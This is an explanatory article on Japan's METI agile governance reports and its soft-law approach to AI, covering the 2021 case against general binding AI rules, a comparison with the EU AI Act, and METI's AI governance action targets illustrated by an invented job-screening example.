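# Japan's METI agile governance program and its soft-law approach to AI

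## The agile governance model, 2019–2022

Agile governance is a model for regulating digital technology that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set out in three reports between July 2020 and August 2022. Under the model, the state sets the goals a technology must meet and leaves most of the method to companies. Officials, companies and citizens then check the results and revise the methods, the rules and sometimes the goals. METI based its guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) on the same ideas.

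The model relies heavily on soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that shape conduct without being legally binding. Hard law is binding and usually backed by orders or penalties. The model kept hard law, but METI wanted statutes to prescribe less about methods and soft law to cover them instead.

### Society 5.0 and the call for "governance innovation"

All three reports start from Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a human-centred society that closely joins digital systems and the physical world. The term comes from the government's 2016 science and technology plan, which counted hunter-gatherer, agrarian, industrial and information societies as the first four stages. In an information society, as METI (2020) explained in *Governance Innovation*, people enter data into digital systems, read the analysis and act on it. In Society 5.0, sensors collect the data, AI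 analyses it and machines act on the result, often with no person in between.

The government had already set out general goals for AI in March 2019, when the Council for Integrated Innovation Strategy, a cabinet-level body, adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The seven principles are human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy protection; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. They carry no penalties and do not specify how a ministry or company should put them into practice.

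Japan held the G20 presidency that year. In June the G20's trade and digital economy ministers issued a statement with a passage headed "Governance Innovation", which promised policies friendlier to innovation and fewer barriers to it. METI set up its Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0 in light of that statement, according to the ministry's announcement in The Living Library's *Governance Innovation ver.2*. The group, led by the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa, wrote all three reports.

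### The 2020 report: goals in place of prescriptions

Under ordinary regulation, the legislature writes detailed duties, inspectors visit at intervals, and authorities or courts punish those who break a rule intentionally or negligently. METI argued that this suits a society in which technology changes slowly, people collect the data and make the decisions, and business stays within national borders. Where those conditions do not hold, detailed rules soon go out of date and yearly inspections miss what happens between visits. A machine-learning system may also cause harm without anyone having acted intentionally or negligently.

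The study group also drew on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that four forces regulate behaviour: law, markets, social norms and architecture, meaning the physical or technical design of a place or system. Companies design the architecture of digital services. Users follow its restrictions, often without knowing it, and officials can hardly inspect it from outside. The study group therefore concluded that companies have to take part in governing because they hold the information a regulator would need, and the rest of the model depends on this conclusion.

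METI gave the reform three aims. Governance *for* innovation means updating rules that block useful new services. Governance *of* innovation means controlling the risks of those services and protecting safety, privacy, democracy and fair competition. Governance *by* innovation means using the technology itself to supervise, for instance by replacing visual inspection with sensors. The first two aims conflict, since removing rules makes new risks harder to control and adding rules slows innovation. The study group addressed this conflict by proposing a different type of rule instead of debating how much to regulate.

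The agile governance model therefore moves from prescriptive regulation, which specifies what a company must do, to goal-based regulation, which sets the result and lets the company choose the means. Japan's 2018 safety guidelines for self-driving vehicles already took this form. They set the goal that automated driving should cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents within the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. The ten requirements that followed were all qualitative and left the engineering to the manufacturer.

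METI listed several drawbacks of goal-based rules. Officials gain wide discretion, so a company may not know what the law forbids. A small firm without experts may be unable to show that it meets the goal. Some companies will do too much to comply and others too little. To address these problems, the study group proposed non-binding guidelines and standards, which companies would write with users, engineers, academics, lawyers and auditors in discussions convened by the government. A company could depart from the guidelines if it explained how else it met the goal. The study group also warned that guidelines would hinder innovation if officials enforced them like law.

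Japan's corporate governance code already required listed companies to "comply or explain", meaning they had to follow a principle or give their reason for departing from it. METI changed this to "comply and explain". A company also has to describe how its system reaches the goal and how it detects and controls risks, and then respond to feedback. METI added this because outsiders learn very little from a bare declaration of compliance when every company has its own method. Checks range from a self-check to an external audit, depending on how much trust the matter calls for. Some of these practices are required by law. A 2020 law on large digital platforms obliges them to disclose their trading terms and submit self-assessments, which METI's minister reviews.

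The study group wanted penalties to depend on a breach's social impact and degree of risk, rather than being uniform for each type of conduct. The government could also publish violations or bar offenders from public contracts. When AI is involved in an accident, it can be hard to identify who is at fault, so a system based on individual blame exposes developers to unpredictable liability and gives them a motive to conceal what went wrong. METI therefore suggested a committee to investigate the causes of serious incidents, along with deferred prosecution agreements. Under such an agreement, a company would avoid criminal sanctions if it had taken adequate precautions, reported the accident, cooperated with investigators and promised to improve its product and development process. Japan had no such procedure, and the study group acknowledged that both substantive and procedural criminal law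 would have to change first.

Consumer credit shows how the stages fit together. Japan's Installment Sales Act set a uniform ceiling on card lending, using criteria such as income and household size. In March 2020 the cabinet adopted a bill to let card companies use data and AI to estimate what each customer could repay. A company could choose its own scoring method, but METI's minister would first have to certify the method and the company's internal controls. The company would then report periodically on late payments, and the authorities could order improvements or revoke the certification if the screening proved seriously inadequate.

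High-pressure gas plants are regulated in a similar way. An ordinary plant must shut down every year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, a plant that uses technologies such as real-time sensor monitoring and has an advanced risk-management system can obtain "super-certified" status and run for up to eight years without stopping, though it must still carry out inspections. METI gave no accident figures for these plants, and the credit scheme was not yet in force when the report appeared, so neither case is evidence that the new approach protects people as well as the old one. Both also depend on a statute and on certification, so neither is close to self-regulation.

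If the model works, the roles of government, companies and individuals all change. The government no longer writes the rules alone, and its work shifts to designing incentives and bringing the parties together. Companies, previously the regulated party, help write the rules and have to account for how they carry them out. Individuals judge products publicly through purchases, reviews and complaints. METI recognized that individuals need information and competing products to choose from in order to do this, so the state still requires disclosure and enforces competition law.

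### The 2021 report: a cycle with two loops

In 2020 the study group treated safety, privacy and fair competition as fairly stable goals, and saw only technology and business models as changing. A year later, in *Governance Innovation Ver. 2*, METI (2021) argued that the goals change too. Everybody may agree on happiness and liberty, but what liberty requires changes once software shapes people's choices. Goals can also conflict, since making a system that handles personal data more transparent can put privacy at risk. On this view, nobody can settle either the goals or the rules in advance, so governance has to be a cycle.

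1. Those responsible for a system, whether a company, a ministry or some other body, analyse its surroundings (technology, markets, existing rules) and the risks that arise from them.
2. They set goals: the benefits they want and the level of risk that the people affected can accept. METI defined risk as the extent of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, and did not aim at zero.
3. They design the system, which includes the organisation and its internal rules as well as the technology. The design should respect six principles: transparency and accountability, adequate options for users, participation, inclusiveness, a proper allocation of responsibility, and remedies.
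4. They operate it, monitor it continuously, and tell those affected about its goals, design, risks and results.
5. They evaluate whether the system has met its goals.
6. They revise the system or the goals, and carry on.

In the inner loop, operators return to step 3 and redesign a system that has missed its goals. In the outer loop, they return to step 1 because the conditions or risks have changed, and ask whether the goals still fit. METI compared the inner loop to "plan, do, check, act", a standard routine for improving business processes, and named the outer loop and the duty to account to outsiders as the two things agile governance adds. Hiroshi Nakagawa, who analysed the draft report in May 2021, also singled out the possibility of changing even the goals on which the rules are based.

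In the card company example, if the scoring model approves too many people who then fall behind, the company has missed its goal and should fix the model. But a model could predict repayment well and still disadvantage applicants of a particular religion, a danger the study group had mentioned in 2020. More accurate prediction would not solve that problem. If the original goals covered only bad debt, someone has to add fairness to them and redesign the system.

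The word "agile" comes from software development, where teams repeat their cycle every week to every month. METI said only that governance cycles may take longer and may involve more people. This leaves a wide range of possible cycle lengths, because a company can evaluate its own software in days while a legislature may need years to revisit a statute.

The cycle can run in a company, a regulator, shared infrastructure such as a payment system, a market or a community. METI used the term "governance of governance" for deciding which of these should be responsible for which goal. In the typical arrangement, the law sets the level of the goals and companies choose the means. Customers and communities rate what the companies do, and where cooperation is useful, the government or a neutral body brings the parties together to build common infrastructure.

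The appropriate mix varies with the risk. The study group thought detailed statutory rules might suit nuclear power plants, while the market alone might often work better for low-risk technologies. Where ordinary customers cannot judge whether a product meets its goals, a specialised neutral body could certify it. METI made such a choice for AI in 2021, when it decided against general binding rules. The mix is also reviewed as part of the cycle, so in principle a goal that companies fail to meet voluntarily can move into hard law. The study group wanted specialised public agencies, open to experts and stakeholders, to do this work. It cited the Digital Architecture Design Center, which Japan had established in May 2020, as a first step.

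### The 2022 update: putting the cycle into practice

Readers of the first two reports had asked how an organisation runs such a cycle. METI (2022) responded with the *Agile Governance Update*. The study group had drafted it by January 2022, and METI opened it to public comment in March and published it in August. The study group kept the core of the model and restated it under three headings: many stakeholders, an agile method, and several layers of governance at once.

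The middle part of the *Update* turns the cycle into a working procedure and moves governance of governance earlier. The 2021 report put it near the end, after the separate discussions of companies, regulation and markets. In the *Update* it follows directly after goal-setting, before anyone designs an individual system. This order is more practical because a company can hardly plan its own controls without knowing what the law, a standard or a certifier will cover.

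The final part deals with the conditions under which people would participate. METI grouped these into opportunities to take part in government policy-making, dialogue with companies about how they govern themselves, and exchange of knowledge between the public and private sectors. The *Update* then covers incentives, treating those for government and for individuals and communities separately from those for business. The earlier reports had focused on incentives for companies.

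The text uses cases from Japan and abroad. Home-sharing had an unclear status under Japan's hotel law until a dedicated statute made it explicitly legal in 2018, after operators had developed their own safeguards and won trust. The Sharing Economy Association certifies its members' services under rules that it based on government guidelines. By contrast, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced a smart-city project for Toronto in 2017 and abandoned it in 2020. METI tentatively attributed the failure to residents' worries about the collection of their data. In 2019, IBM released a set of a million facial images from the photo site Flickr and defended itself by pointing to the photographs' open licences, but some users objected that they had never agreed to such a use. METI concluded that a legal ground is not enough if the people affected have not understood and consented.

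These cases make the need for governance plausible, but they do not test the model, because nobody in them set out to run the full cycle and measure the result. The *Update* also drew on a study that METI commissioned, but its literature review covered only about eight practical examples, which is also a thin base for such an ambitious reform. The idea gained political support faster than it gained evidence. A government committee on digital and administrative reform, established in November 2021, adopted agile governance as one of its common principles, and the OECD had issued its own recommendation on agile regulation the month before.

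### Who is answerable?

One objection to spreading rule-making across ministries, companies and citizens is that nobody is accountable for the rules when something goes wrong. Another is that companies will have the most say in what counts as an acceptable risk, because they know the most about the technology. The study group's membership in 2020 does little to ease these concerns. It consisted of seven professors and six people from companies, law firms and an accounting firm, and the list names no consumer organisation or trade union.

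METI concedes much of this in its reports. In 2020 it wrote that governance by business is prone to conflicts of interest and does not pass through a democratic process as laws do. In 2021 it added that rapidly changing goals and rules make hard law and judicial scrutiny more difficult to apply. In response, it proposed that supervising authorities more actively publish the policies behind each goal, along with codes of conduct and procedural rules that show who is accountable. Small firms would get guidelines and ready-made compliance software, and would have to manage risk only in proportion to their size and exposure.

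The 2021 report is considerably tougher on liability than the term "soft law" suggests. Where a provider can calculate a risk statistically, as with the accident rate of an automated vehicle, METI favoured strict liability, under which the provider compensates the victim whether or not it was at fault and builds the cost into its price. Where the risk could not be calculated, a company that had taken precautions, reported promptly and cooperated could escape sanctions, and METI considered using insurance or public funds to help the victims. The study group also proposed fines based on turnover, rewards for whistleblowers in certain areas, and much lighter treatment for companies that detect and report their own misconduct.

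Calculable risks are difficult to distinguish from incalculable ones. Companies have a strong incentive to classify their accidents as incalculable, and they own most of the data that could prove otherwise. METI admitted that moral hazard and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, might appear in the early stages. It expected both to fade as cases accumulated and the parties shared what they had learned. That would require companies to share candidly, which they may not do.

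Timing was also a problem. A ministry can issue guidelines on its own authority and revise them at any time, but strict liability for AI, turnover-based fines and deferred prosecution all required legislation and were still proposals in 2021. A government that began with the guidelines would be relying on companies to cooperate well before it could penalise those that refused.

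## The 2021 case against general binding rules for AI

In 2021, METI applied the agile governance model to AI and concluded that Japan did not, for the time being, need horizontal regulation, meaning binding rules that cover AI across all sectors. It made this argument in *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0*, an interim report of 15 January, and again in *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1*, the revised version of 9 July. The ministry wanted non-binding guidance for companies, with further rules for particular sectors or uses where necessary.

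### The expert group and the revision

A group of outside experts, chaired by University of Tokyo professor Toshiya Watanabe, wrote both versions for METI. Its fourteen members in January included law professors, practising lawyers, an auditor, an insurance underwriter and managers from companies such as Panasonic, NTT Data and Microsoft Japan, but nobody representing consumers.

METI received eighteen public comments on the interim report and answered them in *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2021). One commenter wrote that consumers fear discrimination through profiling and that the study group seemed to lack a consumer point of view. METI then added the heads of two consumer organisations, and the group grew to nineteen members. Another comment was a request to include experts on discrimination and people from minorities. METI replied that it had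 widened the membership, but the final list includes no organisation that works mainly on discrimination.

The European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021, between the two versions. The experts added a description of the proposal to the second version and compared several of its articles with existing voluntary practice. For instance, the proposed duty to run a risk management system resembled an international standard then in preparation, and the requirements for training data resembled a quality guideline from a Japanese public research institute. On these points, METI and the Commission differed mainly about whether the law should compel companies to take such care, and less about what a careful company should do. METI did not change its conclusion on binding law.

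### Four layers of rules

To compare countries, the experts sorted the rules for AI into layers:

1. **Goals.** These are the AI principles, such as Japan's Social Principles or the five that the OECD published in 2019. They do not depend on any particular technology, and METI saw governments moving towards agreement on them.
2. **Horizontal intermediate rules.** These connect the principles to daily practice in every sector. They can take the form of non-binding guidelines, binding law or international standards.
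3. **Rules for specific targets.** Some cover one use: Illinois requires notice and consent before anyone uses AI on the video of a job interview. Others cover a sector, as in Japanese medicine, where a doctor must take responsibility for the final decision even if AI supports the diagnosis. Others again cover government, as with Canada's directive on automated decisions.
4. **Monitoring and enforcement.**

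The dispute over a general AI law concerns the intermediate layer, where two styles of guidelines already existed. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and a European expert group had each written a commentary that took one principle at a time. Singapore had organised its framework around a company's tasks, such as internal governance and deciding how far a person should be involved in a decision. METI found guidance arranged by principle hard to translate into corporate governance, a finding that favoured Singapore's style.

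### The argument for non-binding guidance

METI accepted the study group's 2020 findings that legislation lags behind technology and that detailed rules can hinder innovation. It therefore favoured goal-based regulation for AI too, and considered the groundwork nearly finished because Japan already had its Social Principles.

A company that accepts a principle such as fairness still has to decide what to test, who approves a system and how to handle complaints. Members of an industry group for AI business had tried to write the principles into their in-house rules and concluded that they needed something practical in between, which METI called an intermediate guideline. It should not be binding, because the study group had already warned that enforcement would hinder innovation. It should also not demand the same controls from every company, because those that suit a large company with long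 experience of AI could deter a small one that has just started.

METI's last premise was that risk depends on use. Facial recognition that unlocks a phone protects the owner against strangers, and many users know it uses AI and can switch it off if it performs badly. Cameras across a city may use similar technology to monitor people who never chose it and cannot easily opt out. A rule on facial recognition itself would treat both uses alike. METI concluded that mandatory rules should never target a technique, and that any such rules should consider the purpose, the scale, the people affected and whether those people can receive notice or refuse.

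The camera example changed between the two versions. In January the experts wrote that it might be necessary to "impose restrictions" on such monitoring to protect privacy, even where the purpose was preventing crime. JEITA, an electronics industry association, objected in *「我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021). It accepted that some rules were needed but did not want the discussion to start from restrictions, and proposed that METI refer instead to operational guidelines that would protect privacy without hindering the social benefits of innovative technology. The July text follows this wording closely. The change is small, but it softened the only example in the argument that pointed towards binding rules, which would have applied to JEITA's own industry.

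For sectors such as cars and healthcare, METI preferred to leave rule-making to the bodies that already regulate them, because AI does not make their decades of experience with safety obsolete. It considered binding requirements that apply across sectors "unnecessary at the moment". If the question came up again, METI said, legislators should weigh benefits as well as risks and consider that better technology might remove some of the risks.

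These premises do not fully support the conclusion. The slowness of legislation and the danger to innovation are reasons to avoid detailed rules, but a statute can also set a binding goal and leave the method open, as METI itself had recommended in 2020. Risk depends on how AI is used, but a horizontal law can also distinguish between uses. The case for non-binding guidance further depends on enough companies acting responsibly without compulsion, and this was the assumption for which METI most needed evidence.

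### The evidence METI used

METI based its conclusion about horizontal law on industry's opinions and on the Consumer Affairs Agency's work to improve consumers' understanding of AI.

The industry opinions came mainly from a European consultation. In July 2020 the Commission had asked for views on soft law, voluntary labels, and mandatory requirements for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other features), for high-risk AI, or for all AI, and on combinations of these options. By METI's account, many companies and industry groups, which would have to pay for compliance, favoured soft law, and none welcomed binding rules for all AI. Many still accepted narrow rules for high-risk AI in principle, and responses to rules on remote biometric identification were generally favourable. METI did not report how many respondents held each view. Its summary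 supports the case against binding rules for all AI, but gives much less support to the case against a law limited to high-risk uses, which is roughly what the Commission went on to propose.

Comments on the interim report tended to agree. The software industry association BSA (2021) said that horizontal requirements were unnecessary at that stage and that any new regulation should focus on specific applications with high risks to the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and U.S.-Japan Business Council (2021), in *Comments on METI's "Interim Report on AI Governance in Japan"*, argued that the same application, put to the same use, can carry different risks depending on how much human oversight it has. A small start-up with very sensitive data may be more dangerous than a large company. If so, even a law that sorts AI by use will sometimes put a system in the wrong class. This is a better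 argument for METI's position than the phone and camera examples, though judging risk this way also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company has done.

Expert hearings raised practical concerns. Companies feared that a checklist would become mandatory in practice, even if it was called voluntary. Those that supplied AI to other businesses said they could not be responsible for everything their customers did with it. Others worried about handing source code and algorithms to the authorities. These concerns help in drafting a guideline, but they are not evidence of whether a voluntary one protects the public.

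The consumer surveys are even weaker evidence against binding rules. In a 2017 survey by Fujitsu Research Institute, the most common answer was that respondents had no specific image of AI or robots yet. The European consumer organisation BEUC reported that 21% of consumers had not heard of AI or did not know what it was used for, and that 43% felt poorly informed. People expected benefits in healthcare and translation and worried about system errors and misuse of their data. METI sensibly concluded that a handbook for consumers is not enough, because they can only use information that companies provide. But consumers' ignorance is at least as good a reason to make disclosure compulsory. BEUC had also criticised the Commission's early plans for high-risk AI for covering too little. METI recorded that criticism in its survey of risk classification but did not use it in its conclusion on binding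 law.

METI had opinions about regulation but no figures on harm from AI in Japan. It could not have compared a general AI law with voluntary rules, since no government had yet adopted such a law. Fourteen EU member states, including France and Sweden, had also called for soft-law solutions in October 2020. METI's judgement against general binding rules "at the moment" was therefore defensible in 2021, but it is a poor basis for a permanent policy.

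A footnote limits the argument further by defining "AI" as "weak AI", in particular machine learning, as opposed to a machine with general intelligence. Most of METI's examples have one clear purpose, such as recognising a face or supporting a diagnosis. A large language model has no single purpose when it is released, so its developer cannot assess its risk from one use. The premise that risk depends on use offers little guidance to the company that builds such a model, although it still holds for a company that applies one.

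### Weaknesses METI acknowledged

METI acknowledged that companies might lack sufficient incentive to use a voluntary guideline. It suggested publicizing the guideline's business value and linking it to concrete benefits, such as extra points for companies that respect the AI principles when they bid to supply AI to the government. JEITA supported this and also wanted private buyers to ask AI vendors whether they have and follow an AI policy. It warned against criteria so demanding that only a few leading companies could meet them. Procurement credit would reward good conduct financially, but only at companies that sell to the government.

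The question came up again after METI published the guideline, when a commenter asked what a company would gain by following it or lose by ignoring it. The commenter feared that without such incentives nobody would consult it. In *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022), METI repeated that AI was still developing and that its risks varied with use and design, so binding horizontal rules were not appropriate for now. It added that AI governance still mattered for keeping risks at an acceptable level and making the most of the benefits. These are reasons for society to want companies to follow the guideline, but they are unlikely to persuade a company that finds it cheaper not to.

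METI preferred to "loosely grasp" how widely companies used the guideline. It proposed a survey and, if use was low, an inquiry into the reasons. A survey can show how many companies say they follow a guideline, but not whether their systems treat people fairly.

Liability also remained unresolved. The study group had already raised the difficulty of establishing fault. In addition, product liability law covers only some cases, and a provider without money cannot compensate anyone. METI called for more discussion of whether to address liability across all sectors or sector by sector.

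Finally, Japan had made little progress on rules for the government's own use of AI, where METI considered the United Kingdom well ahead. Japan partly filled this gap only in 2025, with a guideline on generative AI in government that is listed in *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver.1.1*, an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies. The guideline requires each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer, assess the risks of each system and use check sheets when it buys one.

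### Comparison with the EU's AI Act

The EU chose the kind of horizontal law that METI had advised against, and its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Act covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI for the EU market wherever they are based. A Japanese company that sells AI there must therefore comply, whatever METI recommends in its non-binding guidance at home.

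The Act also sets risk categories in law, whereas METI left classification to each company. The 2021 proposal had four categories: unacceptable systems, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and the rest, for which the Commission only encouraged voluntary measures. Lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates systems by risk but these models by capability. The chapter thus addresses models that METI's focus on individual uses fits badly. The Act's high-risk fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. METI noted in 2021 that experts did not agree on a classification: the Commission's 2020 white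 paper had used two classes, while a German government commission had proposed five.

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, the Act requires impact assessments and a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the legal requirements. Japan's Cabinet Office summarised these duties and those for general-purpose models in a draft report. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documents and disclose information about training data. Developers whose models pose systemic risks, for instance because training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate the models and report incidents. METI relied on "comply and explain" instead of advance approval.

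Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the highest EU fines, for prohibited practices, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Mills also cites the Commission's estimate that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. METI's approach had no equivalent penalty. A company that ignored the guidance risked its reputation and perhaps a contract, and was otherwise subject only to existing law.

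Much of the European law is still not in operation. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by sectoral law. New prohibitions, however, took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, by Danish Standards, explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties applied. In METI's terms, the EU had the binding law but not yet enough of the other intermediate rules that tell companies how to comply.

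### The objection to soft law, and the defence

Soft law tends to influence the companies that need it least. A company that values its reputation will probably act on a guideline, but one that profits from careless profiling has no reason to, and it avoids costs that its more careful competitors bear. Commenters on the interim report raised a similar concern and urged METI to drop the non-binding status. They argued that the principles could not be achieved without concrete measures and some limits on conduct, and that companies should accept this burden. METI replied that it would look for ways to make the guidelines more effective, but with only loose monitoring it could hardly know how many companies were careless.

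The best defence of soft law is that a ministry can correct a mistake in a guideline within months, while the EU had to pass an amending law before its high-risk duties had even begun to apply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment was largely cosmetic and only bought the EU time. Soft law also leaves medical, product safety and privacy law in force, so AI does not go unregulated. And the companies' fear that a voluntary checklist would turn into an obligation suggests that METI's guidance carries some weight.

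That weight depends on someone being able to notice a failure. A business customer can ask an AI vendor for its policy and buy elsewhere if the answer is poor, but a job applicant or borrower who never learns that a system has profiled them can do neither. The 2021 commenter said consumers feared discrimination through profiling.

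## What companies were asked to do, 2021–2022

METI published the first version of the intermediate guideline it had called for, *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2021), on 9 July 2021, the same day as the report that argued against a general AI law. The ministry took comments until 15 September, received twelve submissions and released Version 1.1 on 28 January 2022. Version 1.1, *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022), contains 21 action targets, which are steps a company should take in governing its AI. It also includes hypothetical examples of how companies might carry out each target and a long list of questions for checking individual systems.

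The lead author was Takuya Izumi, a METI official. The working group for the draft consisted of a law professor, three practising lawyers, a manager from NEC and a partner in an audit firm.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and following them gives a company no legal protection. METI warned that a company could set up everything they describe and still fail to comply with the law. It expected companies to use them as a shared reference when doing business with one another.

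### Whom the targets address

The targets apply to companies in three roles. A developer builds or retrains an AI system. An operator runs one, for itself or for others, and has some responsibility for keeping it working properly. A data provider supplies training data. One company can have several roles. "AI system" here means a system built with machine learning, though METI also recommended the guidelines for other software that can replace human judgement in ways its users cannot easily see.

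METI defined a fourth role, the user, who uses a system but is not responsible for operating it. It set no targets for users. When one commenter asked for some, METI replied that the guidelines already covered operators, who serve the end users, and that the Consumer Affairs Agency had a handbook for end users.

The boundary between operator and user matters in hiring. When a commenter asked how these roles applied to an AI interview system, METI used a translation system as its example, saying that a company that buys one and uses it only internally is a user. By that reasoning, an employer that buys a finished hiring tool could fall outside the targets, even though it decides who gets the job. Applicants count only as "potential stakeholders", METI's term for anyone a system might affect.

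### What changed in Version 1.1

Most of the changes were small. Some commenters complained that the roles left out researchers and open-source programmers, so METI limited the definitions to those who develop or operate AI "as a business". It added non-governmental organisations and labour unions to the outsiders whose opinions a company should consider seeking, and added fair competition to the target on sharing information. It also explained more fully what it means for an AI system to be explainable, and deleted a diagram that seemed to show experienced companies violating AI principles more often.

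One commenter wanted the guidelines to state that they had no binding force "at present", warn that parts might become binding, and provide for outside monitoring and certification. METI left the statement on legal force unchanged and, in its reply, cited its earlier conclusion that horizontal duties were unnecessary for the time being.

### The action targets, stage by stage

The targets follow the agile governance cycle, and nearly all of them call for top management to lead. The wording below follows the list in METI's first appendix.

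A company starts by analysing conditions and risks. It should "understand not only positive impacts but also negative impacts, including unintended risks" (1-1), and report them to top management. Before a full launch, it should use the opinions of direct and potential stakeholders to gauge how far society accepts such a system, and check again later (1-2). Unless it considers the negative impacts minor, it should also evaluate its "AI proficiency", meaning its experience, its staff and their knowledge of AI technology and ethics (1-3). By the end, the company should have reviewed past incidents and public opinion, assessed its readiness, and decided whether to stay out of AI, keep to low-risk uses, or go ahead and manage the risks.

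At the second stage, companies should "consider whether or not to set their own AI governance goals" (2-1). They may write an AI policy or adopt Japan's seven Social Principles unchanged. If they set no goals because the possible harm is minor, they need to be able to explain that decision to stakeholders.

System design has the most targets, and gap analysis is the central one. The company compares each system with its goals, evaluates the effects of any gap and decides whether they are acceptable, considering their severity, scope and frequency (3-1). People who do not work directly on the system should take part. Unacceptable effects should lead the company to re-examine the system, whether it is still in design or already in use. But METI added that it "would not be appropriate" to stop a system simply because a gap exists. Three further targets support the analysis:

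- The company should use its industry's standard process for gap analysis, if there is one (3-1-1).
- Operators should tell users about possible gaps and the measures against them, and make a contact point easy to reach (3-1-2).
- Data providers should disclose where the data came from, how they collected and labelled it, and any limits on its use (3-1-3).

The remaining design targets concern people and other companies. Staff should improve their AI literacy (3-2). Companies should share operational problems they cannot solve alone, while protecting trade secrets (3-3). They should also find out how information currently passes between companies (3-3-1) and regularly collect news of rules, good practice and incidents (3-3-2). They should reduce the burden of incidents on users (3-4), divide the work of handling uncertainty to minimise overall harm (3-4-1), and consider preparing and rehearsing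 a response plan (3-4-2). By the end of this stage, a company should have a gap-analysis procedure, a training programme, agreements with its partners and a plan for incidents.

In operation, the company mainly has to keep records. It should record its gap analyses so that it can explain to outsiders how it manages AI (4-1). It should monitor each system in both trial and full use, with the developer's help (4-2). It should also consider publishing information on its AI governance, which listed companies can include in their non-financial reporting (4-3).

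People independent of the management system should then verify that it works (5-1), and the company should consider asking outsiders for opinions (5-2). Finally, the company should repeat the first three targets "in a timely manner" (6-1). METI set no interval. One of its hypothetical companies worries about "governance fatigue" from re-analysing too haphazardly.

Several of these targets only call for a company to "consider" a step. In four of them (1-3, 2-1, 4-3 and 5-2), a company that decides against the step should be prepared to explain why. METI, asked what this meant for the proficiency assessment, replied that the company should be able to give its reason when a stakeholder asks. It also did not expect companies to disclose anything they would keep private under their own reasonable internal standards. This expectation is weaker than the "comply and explain" of 2020, under which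 companies were to explain their methods without being asked.

### How small companies could scale the work down

In a small company, the same person can set the policy and carry it out. One of METI's hypothetical companies has only just started with AI, so it keeps to uses with minor negative impacts, sets no goals and records its reasons. In another, the chief technology officer knows every project, tells the developers what to check and discusses the results at a meeting that includes someone outside development. METI suggested existing courses for training, including an online one that takes about four hours. A company without an audit department can have developers who are not directly involved in the management system check it. METI recognised that these developers may go easy on their colleagues, so in its example they report to an auditor.

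The order of the first three targets creates a problem for inexperienced companies. A company may skip the proficiency assessment if it considers the possible harm minor, so an inexperienced one judges the harm before checking whether it is competent to do so. When a commenter asked for examples of minor harm, METI gave none, on the grounds that each company knows its own situation best. Companies do know their own business best, but probably not the risks of AI. The electronics association JEITA, which supported the guidelines, asked for government measures to improve AI literacy at small companies and start-ups.

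### A worked example: screening job applicants

METI gives no worked example for its gap analysis questions, so the company and all the figures here are invented. A recruitment website hires a developer to build a system that reads job applications and passes the most promising to employers. The website is the operator and the employers are users. The system learns from past hiring decisions.

To assess the risks, the company running the website looks for incidents involving similar systems and learns that a model trained on past decisions can repeat past discrimination. It asks applicants and a labour union what they would accept. Nobody on its staff can read the model's code, so it will depend on the developer for technical checks. It decides to go ahead and manage the risk.

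As its goal, the website adopts a fairness policy that requires the lower of the male and female pass rates to be at least 80% of the higher one. METI does not prescribe a minimum ratio.

In a test on 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, the system passes 300 men (30%) and 180 women (18%), so the women's rate is 60% of the men's. If the men's rate stayed the same, 240 women would have to pass to meet the goal. The website's operator judges this gap unacceptable because it deprives people of a chance at a job and would recur with every vacancy.

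A model can still infer an applicant's sex from other details after that field is deleted. Mizuho Research & Technologies' *令和３年度我が国におけるデータ駆動型社会に係る基盤整備* (2022) records an example that a speaker from the AI company DataRobot gave METI's expert group in November 2021. Most people with doctorates in Japan are men, so a model can infer sex from the degree. The company therefore recorded such people only as university graduates, and accepted that putting fairness first reduces accuracy. The website's developer does the same and retrains the model. The model now passes 28% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 86%. The website also has staff review the rejected applications. A representative of Japan's HR technology association had told the same meeting that humans should be involved as much as possible in hiring, where the person affected has no choice.

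*Monitoring and explanation.* The developer adds automatic logging and shows the website's staff how to read the logs. Six months later, more applicants are changing careers, the pass rates are 27% and 20%, and their ratio has fallen to 74%. The website has the model retrained again. It tells employers about the system's limits and tells applicants that it uses AI and whom to contact. An internal auditor checks the procedure. When the union points out that the policy does not cover age, the website revises the goal itself.

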